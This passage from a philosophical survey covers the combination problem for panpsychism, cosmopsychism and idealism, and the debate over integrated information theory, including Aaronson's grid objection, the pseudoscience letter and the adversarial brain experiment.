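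A Russellian monist might say instead that the walker's pain results from such an arrangement, while a ghost's pain would be basic. Cutter doubts that the same property can be basic in one thing and result from an arrangement in another. Something is a table because of its shape and use, for example, and nothing could be a table as a basic fact about it. The philosopher Geoff Lee offered mass as a counterexample. An object can have a mass of one gram because it consists of two half-gram particles, and presumably a single particle could also have a mass of one gram. Cutter replies that the mass of a compound object is just a sum, which is a different property from the mass that a particle has in its own right. But this looks like a distinction that we would draw only to save the argument, so the argument about ghosts threatens Russellian monism less than the one about yellow.

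Cutter concludes that anyone who abandoned materialism because of zombies must "turn back or else march on to dualism". A Russellian monist can reply that we know much more about structure than about inner natures. We know what sort of thing a structural description is, which gives us reason to think that no such description would reveal a feeling. Chalmers, in *Panpsychism, Emergence, and Russellian Monism*, says that we have no comparable reason to think that the hidden properties posited by panprotopsychism couldn't add up to experience. We can't see how they would, but that may only be because we have no idea what they are.

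Panprotopsychists can plead ignorance more easily than panpsychists, because we know what experiences are and can ask whether many small ones would add up to a large one. James thought they wouldn't. But the more panprotopsychists rely on ignorance, the closer they come to McGinn's view that the answer to the mind-body problem is beyond us. Nagasawa thinks panpsychists end up there too. He argues that even if panpsychism is true, we could never find out how it solves the problem it was meant to solve.

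Goff, who calls Russellian monism "a beautiful theory of matter", gives up the claim that small experiences make up large ones and prefers a version on which human consciousness emerges from the small ones. Chalmers had warned that an experience that merely emerges from the particles in the walker's brain is once again something extra, and then it is hard to say how it moves her leg. In 2013 he divided his confidence about equally between Russellian monism and the dualism that Descartes had defended to Elisabeth, because dualists have trouble explaining how the mind affects the body but don't have to explain how small minds combine.

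## Joining small minds or dividing a large one, since 2006

Galen Strawson's 2006 argument that materialists ought to be panpsychists revived William James's old objection. In *Experiences Don't Sum*, published the same year, the British philosopher Philip Goff doubted, as James had with his twelve men, that small feelings could make up a large one. William Seager had named this the combination problem in 1995. Goff later became one of the best-known defenders of panpsychism. He still accepts most of his early case against it, but he has proposed several ways around the problem.

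### Subjects, qualities and structure

In *The Combination Problem for Panpsychism* (2017), Chalmers distinguishes at least three problems that share that name, and complains that people who solve one often ignore the others.

The subject problem is the one James saw. A subject is anything that has experiences. If every particle in the walker's brain is a subject, it is hard to see why there should be a further subject, the walker, who feels the pain in her toe. It seems the particles could all have their experiences even if she had none.

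The quality problem is how to explain the variety of what we feel. Physicists describe only a handful of basic properties, such as mass and charge. If each has one kind of experience as its inner nature, the walker's pain, the green of the grass and the taste of mint must all come from a handful of basic experiences. Mixing a few pigments can produce many colours, but not the taste of mint. Chalmers also doubts that the mixing would work. Something that is both slightly red and white all over is pink, but a red thing and a white thing side by side don't make anything pink.

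The structure problem gets less attention, though Chalmers thinks it may be the most damaging. When the walker looks across the garden, she sees a smooth stretch of green with the sky above it. Nothing in her brain is laid out like that. Yet if experiences are the inner nature of the brain's physical properties, we would expect them to add up to something laid out like the brain. Chalmers thinks panpsychists should answer that the structure of experience matches the information in the brain. Her brain registers that the sky is above the grass, wherever the cells that do this are. But information is only one of many patterns in the same matter, and it isn't clear why the particles' feelings should add up according to that one.

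Each problem may have a good answer that doesn't help with the other two. Chalmers compares the panpsychist's task to juggling seven balls with both hands tied.

### The itchy twin

Goff's *Why Panpsychism doesn't Help Us Explain Consciousness* (2009) turns the zombie argument against the people who rely on it most. Goff imagines a physical copy of himself that is like an ordinary zombie except that each of its particles feels itchy. If someone sticks a knife in this twin, he screams and runs away, but he feels no pain. There is nothing it is like to be him, although there is something it is like to be each of his particles.

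A functionalist would call Goff's case impossible, because a creature that works just as Goff does must feel what he feels. Panpsychists can't say this, since most of them became panpsychists because they found ordinary zombies conceivable. They might object instead that itching is a poor choice of ingredient, so Goff gives a better example. Suppose he feels cold and tired and smells roast beef. In his "fragmented" twin, one particle feels cold, another feels tired and another smells the beef. All the ingredients are there, but it still seems conceivable that nobody has the three experiences together. If the conceivability of zombies shows that physical facts don't suffice for our experience, the conceivability of this twin seems to show that adding small experiences doesn't suffice either.

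Goff allows one exception. If a single particle in his brain had all of his experience, someone would be having it. This is roughly Leibniz's dominant monad, but Goff thinks the idea is desperate. One particle has very little influence on what a body does, so it would be extraordinary if its experience matched what the whole body was doing. Chalmers adds that all quarks are physically much alike, so if a quark in the walker's head had her experiences, quarks all over the universe should have them too.

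Panpsychists can add something to the small experiences, but Goff replies that whatever they add would work as well without those experiences. They could suppose that a law of nature produces a mind whenever feeling particles form a brain. But a law could do the same with unfeeling particles, which would be property dualism and would not require electrons that feel. Panpsychists could also say that the itchy twin is conceivable but impossible, but a materialist can say the same about ordinary zombies.

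This is a strong argument, but it doesn't show that panpsychists gain nothing. Goff softened it in *How Exactly does Panpsychism Help Explain Consciousness?* (2024). Materialists have to get from quantities to feelings, whereas panpsychists only have to get from some feelings to others, which looks like a shorter step. Even a panpsychist who relies on special laws has only one basic kind of property, while a dualist has two. But Sam Coleman argues in *Combination for Panpsychists* (2012) that leaving another gap in our understanding is fatal to panpsychism, since its whole appeal was to close one.

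### A bond between minds

In *The Phenomenal Bonding Solution to the Combination Problem*, Goff compares combining subjects with stacking Lego. Seven bricks piled up make a tower, but seven subjects who each see one colour of the spectrum don't seem to make an eighth who sees white. Goff once thought the difference was that we can't conceive of the piled bricks without the tower. He now thinks we can, because James's view that a pile is one thing only to an onlooker may be false but doesn't contradict itself. Goff now argues that what we can conceive about Lego proves little, because having the idea of plastic doesn't tell us fully what plastic is. He thinks that attending to a pain, however, does tell us what it is to feel that way. He concludes that if we can conceive of small subjects existing without a large one, that is a real possibility.

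But this is only a claim about the subjects existing. The parts of an engine can lie on a garage floor without forming an engine, and we don't conclude that engines have some further ingredient. Similarly, Goff suggests, small subjects might make a large one only when they stand in a certain relation to each other, which he calls phenomenal bonding. He admits that we have no idea what this relation is like. He explains that our senses show us bodies and introspection shows each of us one mind, so nobody can observe two minds and how they are connected. For all we know, bonding is the inner nature of some familiar relation, such as being a certain distance apart.

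The explanation is good, but "bonding" remains a name for whatever solves the problem. Chalmers thinks the idea is among the more promising ones, but he can't see how the bond could extend just far enough. Suppose it passes from one particle to the next, so that if A is bonded to B and B to C, all three share a mind. Everything in the universe is at some distance from everything else, so if distance is the bond, there is one enormous mind and the walker has none of her own. If the bond doesn't pass along, each pair of particles has its own mind, and the walker still has none. The bond would need to hold throughout her brain and stop at her skull, and no basic relation in physics does that.

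Most people would say that particles make a mind when they make a living creature, or at least its brain. Goff objects that there is no exact moment at which a sperm and an egg become an organism, or at which a dying animal becomes a corpse. "Tall" is vague only because we haven't decided whether it starts at six feet or six feet one, but a decision about words can't settle whether a dying animal still feels anything. A panpsychist could instead say that *any* particles make a mind, including the ones in the walker's nose, her neighbour's teeth and the planet Venus. That avoids the vague boundary but conflicts with common sense.

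### Shared feelings

James had said that each feeling is shut in its own skin. Luke Roelofs, whose 2014 doctoral thesis grew into a book, disagrees and holds that one feeling can belong to several subjects at once. A car has a dent because its door has one, and there is only one dent. In the same way, according to Roelofs, a whole can inherit experiences from its parts, so the walker's mind overlaps with smaller minds in her brain. Most materialists already hold a similar view, since they think that she feels pain because her brain does and don't suppose that there are two pains.

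On the simplest version of the view, however, every whole inherits the experiences of its parts, so the stone in the grass feels whatever its particles feel, and the object made up of the stone and the walker feels whatever both of them feel. Chalmers's version of panpsychism attributes experience to the stone's particles but not to the stone, and Roelofs gives up that advantage. Chalmers also objects that we can conceive of parts having experiences that the whole doesn't inherit. Even if wholes do inherit experiences, that doesn't obviously give the walker a single experience combining cold, tiredness and roast beef, which Goff's fragmented twin lacked.

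A related difficulty is that our experience doesn't seem to consist of billions of tiny ones. Roelofs, in *Consciousness, Revelation, and Confusion* (2020), explains that panpsychists can't just call appearances misleading, because a materialist could then say that pain only appears to be different from brain activity. But if looking inward revealed everything about an experience, we should notice its tiny ingredients. We should also notice what seeing red has in common with tasting mint, if both are blends of the same few qualities. Roelofs therefore argues that having experiences teaches us enough about them to refute materialism, but not enough to refute panpsychism. The small qualities might be there but confused, much as Leibniz thought we hear the roar of the sea without being able to pick out the sound of each wave. However, the more panpsychists say we miss about our experiences,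 the harder it is for them to insist that those experiences couldn't turn out to be nerve signals.

### New minds, and no small ones

Emergent panpsychists accept James's conclusion that the hundred-and-first feeling is new, and say that nature produces it. Bruentrup takes this view from Alfred North Whitehead, the English mathematician and philosopher, who thought that the world keeps producing new individuals, each with a unity of its own. He holds it partly because, if the walker's mind is nothing more than the minds of her particles, it is doubtful that *she* ever does anything. Emergence gives her a mind of her own, which is what people ordinarily believe they have.

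As Chalmers had warned, this view conflicts with causal closure. The new mind must either have no effects or move the particles, which raises again Elisabeth's question to Descartes about how a mind can move a body. Bruentrup accepts that the whole can influence its parts. He also concedes that if panpsychists lose the simplicity that made their view attractive, dualism may be the better choice, because it fits common sense better.

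Seager has tried to avoid the competition between old minds and new by proposing that small subjects cease to exist when they fuse, leaving only the large one. Something similar happens in physics, where particles can become "entangled" so that only the whole group has a complete state of its own. But physicists don't seem to find lasting entanglement on the scale of a brain, and Chalmers doubts that the state of an entangled brain would be anything like the experience of looking across a garden.

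Coleman avoids small subjects in another way. In *Panpsychism and Neutral Monism* he argues that if matter at bottom consists of qualities that nobody experiences, there are no small subjects to add up. He still has to explain how anyone comes to be aware of a quality, and he says that, roughly, someone is aware of a quality if it plays the right part in how they function. Chalmers objects that we can conceive of a creature whose qualities play all the right parts and who is aware of none of them. Coleman's view agrees with common sense that electrons feel nothing, but it allows that something very like the hurt of a stubbed toe may exist where nobody is hurting.

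Angela Mendelovici argues in *Panpsychism’s combination problem is a problem for everyone* that any theory of mind, not just panpsychism, has to explain how separate experiences, such as seeing the stone and feeling the toe, come together in one. She concludes that since nobody can do this, we are probably ignorant of something important about how minds combine, and panpsychists may appeal to that ignorance too. She is right that the unity of experience is a puzzle for everyone, but panpsychists have to unite experiences that already belong to somebody else, whereas materialists and dualists only have to unite the experiences of one person.

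### Starting with the universe

If small minds don't combine into a large one, perhaps they derive from a large one instead. The American philosopher Jonathan Schaffer argued in 2010 that the universe is more basic than its parts. Physics gives this some support, because one can think of particles as local disturbances in fields that fill all of space. Cosmopsychists add that the universe is conscious and that our minds derive from its mind. Itay Shani defended such a view in 2015, Yujin Nagasawa and Khai Wager soon afterwards, and Goff in his 2017 book *Consciousness and Fundamental Reality*.

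Fechner also believed in minds larger than ours, but he thought of the Earth as an angel. Goff doesn't think the universe needs to be intelligent or to want anything in order to account for our consciousness, and he suggests that most of its experience may be meaningless. So it is easy to exaggerate how bizarre the view is. It is still bizarre, but it doesn't require the stone to consist of things with little minds of their own, and it allows that the stone was lying in the grass before the walker came.

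The combination problem now returns in reverse. We have to explain how one mind yields billions of limited ones, since we can conceive of a universe that has all its experiences while nobody else exists. Shani compares each of us to a vortex, which has a real place and shape but is nothing but moving water. This helps us see how something distinct can be an activity of something larger, but not why an activity within someone else's experience should be a person. As Chalmers points out, the visual part of your experience isn't a second subject who can only see. Goff's 2017 answer also relies on something unknown, a further aspect bound up with the universe's consciousness that makes it possible for one mind to contain others.

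Miri Albahari raised another worry, much like Bayle's about Spinoza's God. If the universe has all our thoughts, it believes both that there is a God and that there isn't.

### The witch's headache

In a 2024 paper, Goff describes a way of dividing the large mind that is meant to avoid these problems. He asks us to imagine a wicked witch who gets headaches and passes each one to somebody walking by. The stranger gets the witch's own headache, not a new one that resembles it, and she no longer has it. Goff proposes that the universe does this with us. When a brain reaches the right condition, a basic law brings a new subject into existence, and that subject takes over some of the experiences the universe was having in that place. When the person dies, the universe gets those experiences back.

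The universe's experience of a brain would be far more detailed than ours, since it would match every physical detail, so Goff needs a second law to reduce it. He compares this with someone who sees a lake with trees and birds, and who passes the sight of the trees and birds to somebody else while keeping the sight of the lake. A person inherits only the part of the universe's experience that matches the information neuroscientists connect with consciousness. The universe keeps the rest, so it never has that person's opinions and needn't contradict itself.

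Starting from one large mind answers the structure problem better than any view that starts from particles. Goff gives the example of six feelings whose brain states happen to lie in a circle. The person who has them doesn't experience a circle, because having experiences arranged in a certain way is different from experiencing that arrangement. If the walker's mind were a collection of tiny feelings, it would be hard to explain how the walker experiences a garden. If we start with one rich experience that already has things arranged in it, we only have to leave things out to get the walker's experience.

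Goff also claims to have solved the problem about causes. The feelings that move the walker's leg are the inner nature of the fields in her brain, and they have the same effects whether they belong to her or to the universe. That is why physiologists find nothing unusual in conscious brains. But it follows that her leg would have jerked away from the stone even if the law had never brought her into existence. Goff replies that the subject isn't idle, because feelings can't exist without someone to have them, or else because a subject is just a bundle of feelings. Perhaps so, but although the walker's pain makes her hop, as she always thought, it would have the same effect if it belonged to some other subject.

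### Three kinds of idealism

Chalmers remembers hearing as a student that one starts as a materialist, becomes a dualist, then a panpsychist, and ends up as an idealist. He has never been able to trace the saying and wonders whether he imagined it. The last step is short. Someone who thinks that experience is the inner nature of mass and charge may ask why anything else, such as space, should be an exception. If there are no exceptions, the world is entirely mental, as idealists hold.

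Chalmers sorts idealists by whose experiences they take to be basic:

| Kind | Basic experiences | Past examples | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro-idealism | those of the smallest things | Leibniz, roughly | combining small minds; explaining space |
| Macro-idealism | those of people and perhaps other animals | Mill; Berkeley, if we leave out God | the stone that nobody sees |
| Cosmic idealism | those of the universe or a god | some Hindu and Buddhist schools; Hegel, roughly | dividing one mind into many |

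He also distinguishes anti-realist idealism from realist idealism. For an anti-realist, the existence of a stone in the grass consists in there being the right appearances of a stone. For a realist, the stone exists whether or not it appears to anyone, and physicists describe its structure correctly, but what has that structure is mental. Most people who reject idealism have the anti-realist kind in mind. In a survey of philosophers that Chalmers helped run, 4.3 per cent accepted idealism about the external world. He admits that the question offered "non-skeptical realism" as a rival answer, which left no obvious place for someone who believed in both, though he doubts that this made much difference.

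Chalmers argued against Mill that separate possible appearances would agree with each other only by an enormous coincidence, which he calls the explanatory objection. Michael Pelczar tried to answer it in 2015. He holds that facts about what we would experience under various conditions are basic, but that a relatively small group of them, corresponding to the laws of nature and the starting conditions, accounts for the rest. Chalmers replies that the group is still vast, because the laws seem to hold wherever anyone might look. It would be much simpler if something existed there for the laws to apply to. For Berkeley that was God's mind, but anyone who adds an outside cause of our appearances no longer explains everything by the experiences of people and animals.

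Realist idealists don't have this problem, and they still accept that the stone is real. But the micro version has trouble explaining how the stone is related in space to the grass around it. If everything is mental, the distance between two particles must be a mental relation between two minds, and nobody has thought of a plausible one. Spatial relations are easier to explain within a single mind, since the walker's visual field already has the sky above the grass. This is one reason Chalmers prefers cosmic idealism, which he thinks is about as promising as any form of panpsychism, though he finds no position on mind and body plausible.

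If the experiences of the cosmic mind he describes follow the laws of physics exactly, however, it hardly thinks at all, and it is unclear why we should call it a mind. Chalmers tries to make it more like us by suggesting that a vastly intelligent being might imagine whole universes in detail to find out what would happen in them. Ours could be one of those universes, and the stone, the toe and the pain would then be part of what the being imagines. It would have reasons and interests, but physicists could not discover them.

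### One patient, many personalities

Bernardo Kastrup suggests that each of us is an alter of a single cosmic mind, so one mind doesn't quite yield many. Alters are the several personalities that one patient seems to have in dissociative identity disorder, formerly called multiple personality, and one alter may not know what another is thinking. As Chalmers develops the suggestion, the walker and her neighbour are the same subject, who is having both sets of experiences now but can't get at the neighbour's while being the walker.

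Unlike Goff's bonding and Shani's vortices, this proposal has something like an actual case to support it. The value of that case depends on what is happening in the patients, which philosophers disagree about. Some think there are several subjects in one body, in which case the example raises the question again instead of answering it. Patients also have brains, which can make memories available to one process and not to another, and it isn't clear what could do this in the universe at large.

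On Kastrup's view, the stone still exists in the cosmic mind when no alter is looking at it. He can also say that pain moves the leg, because everything, including the leg, is experience. But he has to deny that the walker and her neighbour are two people, a belief that people hold about as confidently as any. He also has to say that she is having billions of experiences that she doesn't know about. Some Buddhist traditions hold that meditation can bring a person closer to a wider consciousness, and if they are right, she might one day become aware of those experiences.

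### Idealism without God

In *Idealism without God*, Helen Yetter-Chappell keeps the part of Berkeley's view that explains how a stone exists when nobody sees it. Berkeley's God perceives everything and also has a will, knowledge and purposes. Yetter-Chappell removes the will, the knowledge, the purposes and the person who has them. She keeps only the experiences of everything there is, including the stone's cold and its grey from every angle. These experiences belong to a single unity, much as the walker's pain and her view of the garden belong together in her, but nobody has them. When the walker looks at the stone, her mind overlaps with this unity, so the grey she sees is part of the stone itself.

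In 1921 Russell also took a table to consist of appearances at every place, seen or not. Yetter-Chappell differs in counting these appearances as experiences and binding them into one. On her view the stone really is grey and cold, just as it looks and feels, and it was like that before anyone came. Most of the compromise views since Kant have had to give up that belief. For Russellian monists, for example, the stone has a hidden nature quite unlike anything we see. But Yetter-Chappell's view also requires the greyness and cold to be experiences that nobody is having, and most people think an experience without an owner makes no sense. Chalmers isn't sure he can make sense of it.

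He also asks what explains the order among the experiences in such a unity. Yetter-Chappell can answer that laws of nature do, as others say about matter. This seems fair, because her experiences exist whether or not anyone looks, unlike Mill's mere possibilities. Human minds are harder to fit in. Chalmers reads her as holding that they arise from the larger unity as something new. If so, the walker's leg is part of the unity and obeys its laws, while the walker's pain is an addition to it. Either the pain changes what happens in the unity, and physicists should be able to find a gap in those laws, or it changes nothing there, and the walker would have hopped without it.

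## The dispute over integrated information theory since 2004

Goff suggested that small minds make up a large one when a special bond connects them, but he couldn't say which particles have the bond. Giulio Tononi, a neuroscientist and psychiatrist at the University of Wisconsin, thinks he can calculate which collections of matter are conscious. He published the first version of his integrated information theory in 2004 to explain some puzzling facts about the brain, and the panpsychist conclusions came later.

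The cerebellum, at the back of the head, has about 69 billion nerve cells and the cerebral cortex only about 16 billion, yet people stay conscious after losing the cerebellum but not after losing the cortex. We also lose consciousness in dreamless sleep, although the brain remains active. So consciousness doesn't seem to depend on the number of cells or the amount of activity. Tononi proposed that it depends on how far the cells act as a single whole.

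### Two units and a cut

Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, present the version of the theory that Tononi's group now uses. They start from features that they think every experience must have, such as unity. Someone who wakes up in a white room, for example, sees its left and right sides in one experience. They infer that whatever physical thing has the experience must also be a whole, so that anyone who considered its parts separately would miss some of what it can do. Phi measures how much that person would miss.

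Suppose two units, A and B, can each be on or off and update once a second. In one arrangement, each unit keeps its own state. In another, each unit copies the state the other had a second earlier. If A is on and B is off, we can say exactly what will happen next in either arrangement. The units will stay as they are in the first and swap states in the second.

Now suppose we cut the units off from each other, so that each receives the result of a coin toss in place of the other's signal. In the first arrangement this makes no difference, so phi is zero, and there are really two separate things. In the second, there are now four equally likely outcomes instead of one, so we lose two bits of information (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question). On a simple version of the measure, phi is therefore two.

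We can cut a larger system in many ways, and its phi depends on the cut that does the least damage. If we put two of the copying pairs side by side without connecting them, the four units together have a phi of zero, because cutting between the pairs loses nothing. The current definition is more complicated. It covers the past as well as the future, and it uses one measure to find which units form a whole and another, written with a capital letter, for how much consciousness that whole has.

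### Only the maximum counts

The cortex has a phi above zero, but so does the cortex without one of its cells, and so do countless other overlapping groups of cells. If each had a mind, the walker with the sore toe would share her head with billions of others who felt almost the same. Tononi rules this out by holding that a set of units is conscious only if its phi is higher than that of every set that overlaps it. He justifies this by pointing out that experience has definite limits. The person waking in the white room sees what is in front of them and doesn't have a second experience of just the left half.

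This rule also implies that most crowds and heaps don't have minds. People in a crowd affect one another far less than the cells in each person's brain do, so each brain has a higher phi than the crowd. The grains in a heap of sand hardly affect one another. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, deny that groups of people or heaps of sand have experiences. Christof Koch, a neuroscientist and the theory's best-known advocate, says in Nautilus' *A Clash of Perspectives on Panpsychism* that he doesn't think a stone or a planet has a soul either, though bacteria might be conscious. He calls the theory a "more quantitative, more scientific form of panpsychism".

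The rule avoids James's objection to combining minds. While the walker is awake, the particles in the conscious part of her brain have no experiences of their own, so no small feelings need to add up to hers. Particles elsewhere do have experiences. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, explain that on this theory every bit of matter belongs to exactly one conscious patch of space at any time. The patches in a stone would be tiny and have hardly any experience. Barrett and colleagues suggest that anyone who dislikes the word "panpsychism" could call this "proto-consciousness", but that would only change the label, because on the theory these patches differ from a human mind only in complexity.

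The rule has the strange consequence that whether a person feels anything depends partly on what is going on outside her brain. In *Can Integrated Information Theory Explain Consciousness?* (Scientific American), John Horgan imagines people at a workshop communicating so intensely that the group's phi rises above that of any member. The group would then become conscious, and its members would stop being conscious. Mørch has objected that this dependence conflicts with Tononi's own starting point, that an experience exists for itself.

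### Codes, grids and a blank wall

In 2014 the American computer scientist Scott Aaronson attacked the theory in a blog post, *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*. He asked only that a theory tell us which systems are conscious, not why there is any consciousness, and that it agree with common sense wherever common sense has a clear answer. He didn't much mind that Tononi attributed a little consciousness to thermostats, but he objected that the theory would give some very simple systems far more of it than we have.

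Aaronson's example is a system that turns one list of numbers into another. It treats the first list as the coefficients of a formula, so that 3, 5 and 2 become 3 + 5x + 2x², and works out the formula's value at several points. At 1, 2 and 3, the values are 10, 21 and 36. If we change the 5 to a 6, all three values change, to 11, 23 and 39. Because every output depends on every input, cutting the system in two anywhere loses a lot of information. Aaronson calculated that with a list of about a hundred trillion numbers, which he thought existing computers could handle, phi would be higher than any plausible value for a human brain. Yet the system only does the kind of arithmetic DVD players use to correct errors.

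Aaronson argued that a circuit can be highly integrated even if, as in real circuits, each part connects to only a few others, because engineers know how to design sparse networks in which every large group of parts still depends heavily on the rest.

Tononi accepted the conclusion in a fourteen-page reply, which Aaronson published. He added that the network needn't be cleverly designed, because a flat square grid of XOR gates, which are simple switches that compare their inputs, would be conscious if it was large enough. Cutting a grid of a thousand by a thousand gates in half breaks about a thousand connections, whereas a single line of the same million gates can be cut in half by breaking one. The phi of a grid therefore keeps growing as the grid gets larger, until it exceeds that of any brain, while the phi of a line stays tiny. According to Tononi, it makes no difference whether the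 gates are on or off.

Tononi tried to make this easier to believe by asking Aaronson to stare at a blank wall. The experience seems empty, but it includes a vast number of places, each to the left or right of others and nearer or farther away. Tononi thinks that something in the brain must have the same structure, and that a grid has it. In *Giulio Tononi and Me*, Aaronson objects that looking at a rope is also a structured experience, with every point to the left or right of every other. Yet under Tononi's theory, a line of gates isn't conscious. Aaronson also warns against confusing the experience of seeing a wall with what it is like to be a wall.

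### When does a strange result refute a theory?

Tononi compared Aaronson's appeal to common sense with the old certainty that the Sun goes round the Earth. In his view, we should test a theory of consciousness against facts about the brain, such as those about sleep and the cerebellum. Aaronson replied with the example of a new thermometer on which boiling water is colder than ice. We would say that the thermometer was broken, not that its inventor had made a discovery about heat, because by "hot" we mean whatever boiling water has more of than ice. He thinks we likewise start from clear cases of what is conscious, such as people, and what isn't, such as rocks, walls and error-correcting codes. We need a theory for the hard cases, such as fetuses and fish, but in his view a theory that gets the clear ones wrong is about something other than consciousness.

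The comparison is good but not perfect, because we have used thermometers to correct some of our confident judgements. In cold weather a metal railing feels much colder than a wooden one at the same temperature. We trust the thermometer because its readings match our judgements about ice and boiling water, and because we can explain our mistake by how quickly metal takes heat from the hand. Tononi could try the same defence. We judge whether things are conscious mainly by how they behave, and a grid does very little, so we might well fail to notice any experiences it had.

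Aaronson also goes too far if he means that a conscious wall would contradict what we mean by "conscious". Fechner thought that plants have feelings, and he meant "feelings" in the ordinary sense. Each of us knows what consciousness is from our own case, and nothing in that knowledge rules out a conscious wall.

But Tononi can't set clear cases aside, since he relies on them himself. He counts the cerebellum's low phi as evidence for his theory because neuroscientists agree that the cerebellum isn't conscious. Aaronson asks how they know. People who lose their cerebellum can tell us that their own experience has hardly changed, but the cerebellum may have had a separate experience that nobody could report. Tononi's rule even allows a head to contain two conscious systems if they don't overlap. If we can dismiss this possibility as implausible, it is hard to see why we can't dismiss the conscious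 grid for the same reason.

The grid counts heavily against the theory, though it doesn't refute it outright. Astronomers who followed Copernicus eventually had a great deal of independent evidence that the Earth moves, but nobody has independent evidence about whether grids are conscious. The only reason to think they are is the theory itself, which is supported by evidence from human brains and by axioms that Aaronson finds less certain than the fact that his toaster isn't conscious.

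Pautz (2015), in *What is Integrated Information Theory a Theory Of?*, agrees with critics that the theory makes weird predictions, and asks what it could even mean for a grid to have ten times as much consciousness as a person. Barrett and colleagues try to make the prediction about grids less extreme by arguing that we shouldn't measure consciousness by phi alone. On their view, a grid whose gates are all off would have only an unchanging experience of empty space. They admit that this is still counterintuitive, but think it much less so than a grid with a richer mental life than ours. That seems right, but part of their reply depends on the grid being idle, which Aaronson's number-mixing system is not.

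### The charge of pseudoscience

In September 2023, 124 researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. They objected that on some interpretations even plants would be conscious. In an extract in Daily Nous' *The Study of Consciousness, Accusations of Pseudoscience, and Bad Publicity*, they wrote that, given the theory's "panpsychist commitments", the label should apply until the theory as a whole was testable. They thought experimenters had so far tested only parts of it that many other theories share.

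The signatories' first complaint, that the theory has bizarre consequences, is weak, because relativity is scientific and also has consequences that most people find absurd. Their second complaint, that the theory can't be tested, is more serious. In Scientific American's *Prominent Consciousness Theory Is Slammed as Bogus Science*, Liad Mudrik, a neuroscientist at Tel Aviv University, said that she and her colleagues had tested the theory and "managed to falsify one of its predictions". If so, the theory can't be wholly untestable. But the signatories could answer that the failed prediction was about human brains, so the result isn't evidence about plants.

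The argument continued in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025. Klincewicz, Cheng and colleagues set out the critics' case at greater length in *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?*. Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues replied in *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?* that the attack showed a crisis in the dominant approach, computational functionalism, which holds that the right computation is enough for a mind. Integrated information theory is incompatible with this approach. Tononi and Koch had argued in 2014 that a digital computer would experience next to nothing even while faithfully simulating a human brain, because what matters is how its parts physically affect one another. Koch thinks, however, that a brain built out of wires and transistors might be conscious. Gomez-Marin and Seth (2025) assessed the charge critically in *A science of consciousness beyond pseudo-science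 and pseudo-consciousness* and looked for lessons the field could learn from the quarrel.

### The adversarial test

Mudrik was referring to an experiment that researchers began planning in 2018. It tested integrated information theory against its main rival, global neuronal workspace theory, which the French neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and others developed. According to Dehaene, we become conscious of something when a network that includes the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, broadcasts it widely. Tononi thinks consciousness probably depends mainly on the back of the cortex. Supporters of both theories agreed in advance on the design and on what would count as failure, and neutral teams collected and analysed the data.

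In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (*Nature*, 2025), Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues studied 256 people. They scanned 120 with fMRI, which tracks blood flow, and recorded the brain's magnetic fields in 102. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains. Participants saw faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds each, and watched for a few particular ones.

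| Question | Tononi's side predicted | Dehaene's side predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is there information about the picture? | Mostly at the back | At the front too | Kind of picture: both; which way a face was turned: clear at the back, almost absent at the front |
| How long does the activity last? | As long as the picture | A burst when it appears and another when it goes | Lasting activity at 25 of 657 electrodes at the back; none of 655 at the front showed both bursts |
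| Which areas act in step? | Areas at the back, throughout | Front and back, briefly | Neither, on the measure agreed in advance |

Tononi's side did better on the first two questions, but even those results were mixed. Information about which way a face was turned faded after half a second, while people could still see the face. Ferrante and colleagues regard the third result as the most direct challenge to integrated information theory, which holds that the connections within the network determine what we experience. Poor coverage might partly explain the failure, since one analysis had only 12 electrodes in the earliest visual areas, against 472 in the prefrontal cortex. Poor coverage doesn't explain the missing second burst that Dehaene's side predicted, because the electrodes at the front had picked up strong responses when the pictures appeared.

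Few scientists seem to have changed their minds. Zimmer (2025), in *The New York Times*, quotes Hakwan Lau, who helped write the open letter, as doubting that the results had affected the theories. Joel Snyder, another critic, said other theories could have yielded the same predictions.

### From brains to grids

Ferrante and colleagues say that they tested claims about where in the brain consciousness arises, and that the mathematical core of either theory is hard to test directly. Tononi could therefore give up his claim about the back of the cortex and keep phi. Nobody calculated phi for any of the 256 people, and at present nobody could. Barrett and colleagues explain that the formula requires a system's next state to depend only on its present one. In the usual models of the brain, the next state also depends on earlier ones, so the formula gives no answer. Researchers have calculated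 phi only for small imaginary systems like the pair of units.

Supporters of the theory have an indirect measure of integrated information that works well. They send a magnetic pulse into the brain and record how complex the response is. The response is simpler in deep sleep and under anaesthesia than when people are awake, and doctors have used the measure to assess patients with brain injuries. Barrett and colleagues compare it to a country's national income, which gives some indication of how well people live but does not measure it. They add that supporters of other theories can explain the same results.

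Even if all of Tononi's predictions had succeeded, we would have learned very little about thermostats or grids, because everyone in the experiment was an awake person who could see the pictures. Someone could accept that human consciousness depends on integration at the back of the cortex and deny that integration produces consciousness anywhere else. Barrett and colleagues call this kind of modest theory "weak" integrated information theory, and the panpsychist consequences follow only from the strong one. Likewise, the failed prediction about connections counts against Tononi's account of the brain but doesn't show that simple things feel nothing.

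Scientists sometimes rely on a theory about things they can't examine, as when they use laboratory physics to work out what happens inside stars. To do the same with phi, they would first need a definition that applies to real brains, and then evidence that phi predicts what people experience better than rival measures do. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes Tononi and Koch, describes the next comparison of the two theories, in monkeys and mice. Most people already believe that those animals are conscious, so we won't learn from the result whether a grid is conscious.

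## The argument that every theory of mind offends common sense, 2011 to 2025

Scott Aaronson rejected integrated information theory because it implies that a large enough grid of switches is conscious. Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, thinks that anyone who rejects theories of mind for reasons like this will end up with none. In 2014 he argued that every well-developed theory of how mind and matter are related conflicts sharply with common sense, which he calls universal bizarreness. He also argued for universal dubiety, the thesis that nobody has enough evidence to compel belief in any of these theories. He concluded that something it would be crazy to believe about the mind is true, a view he called "crazyism".

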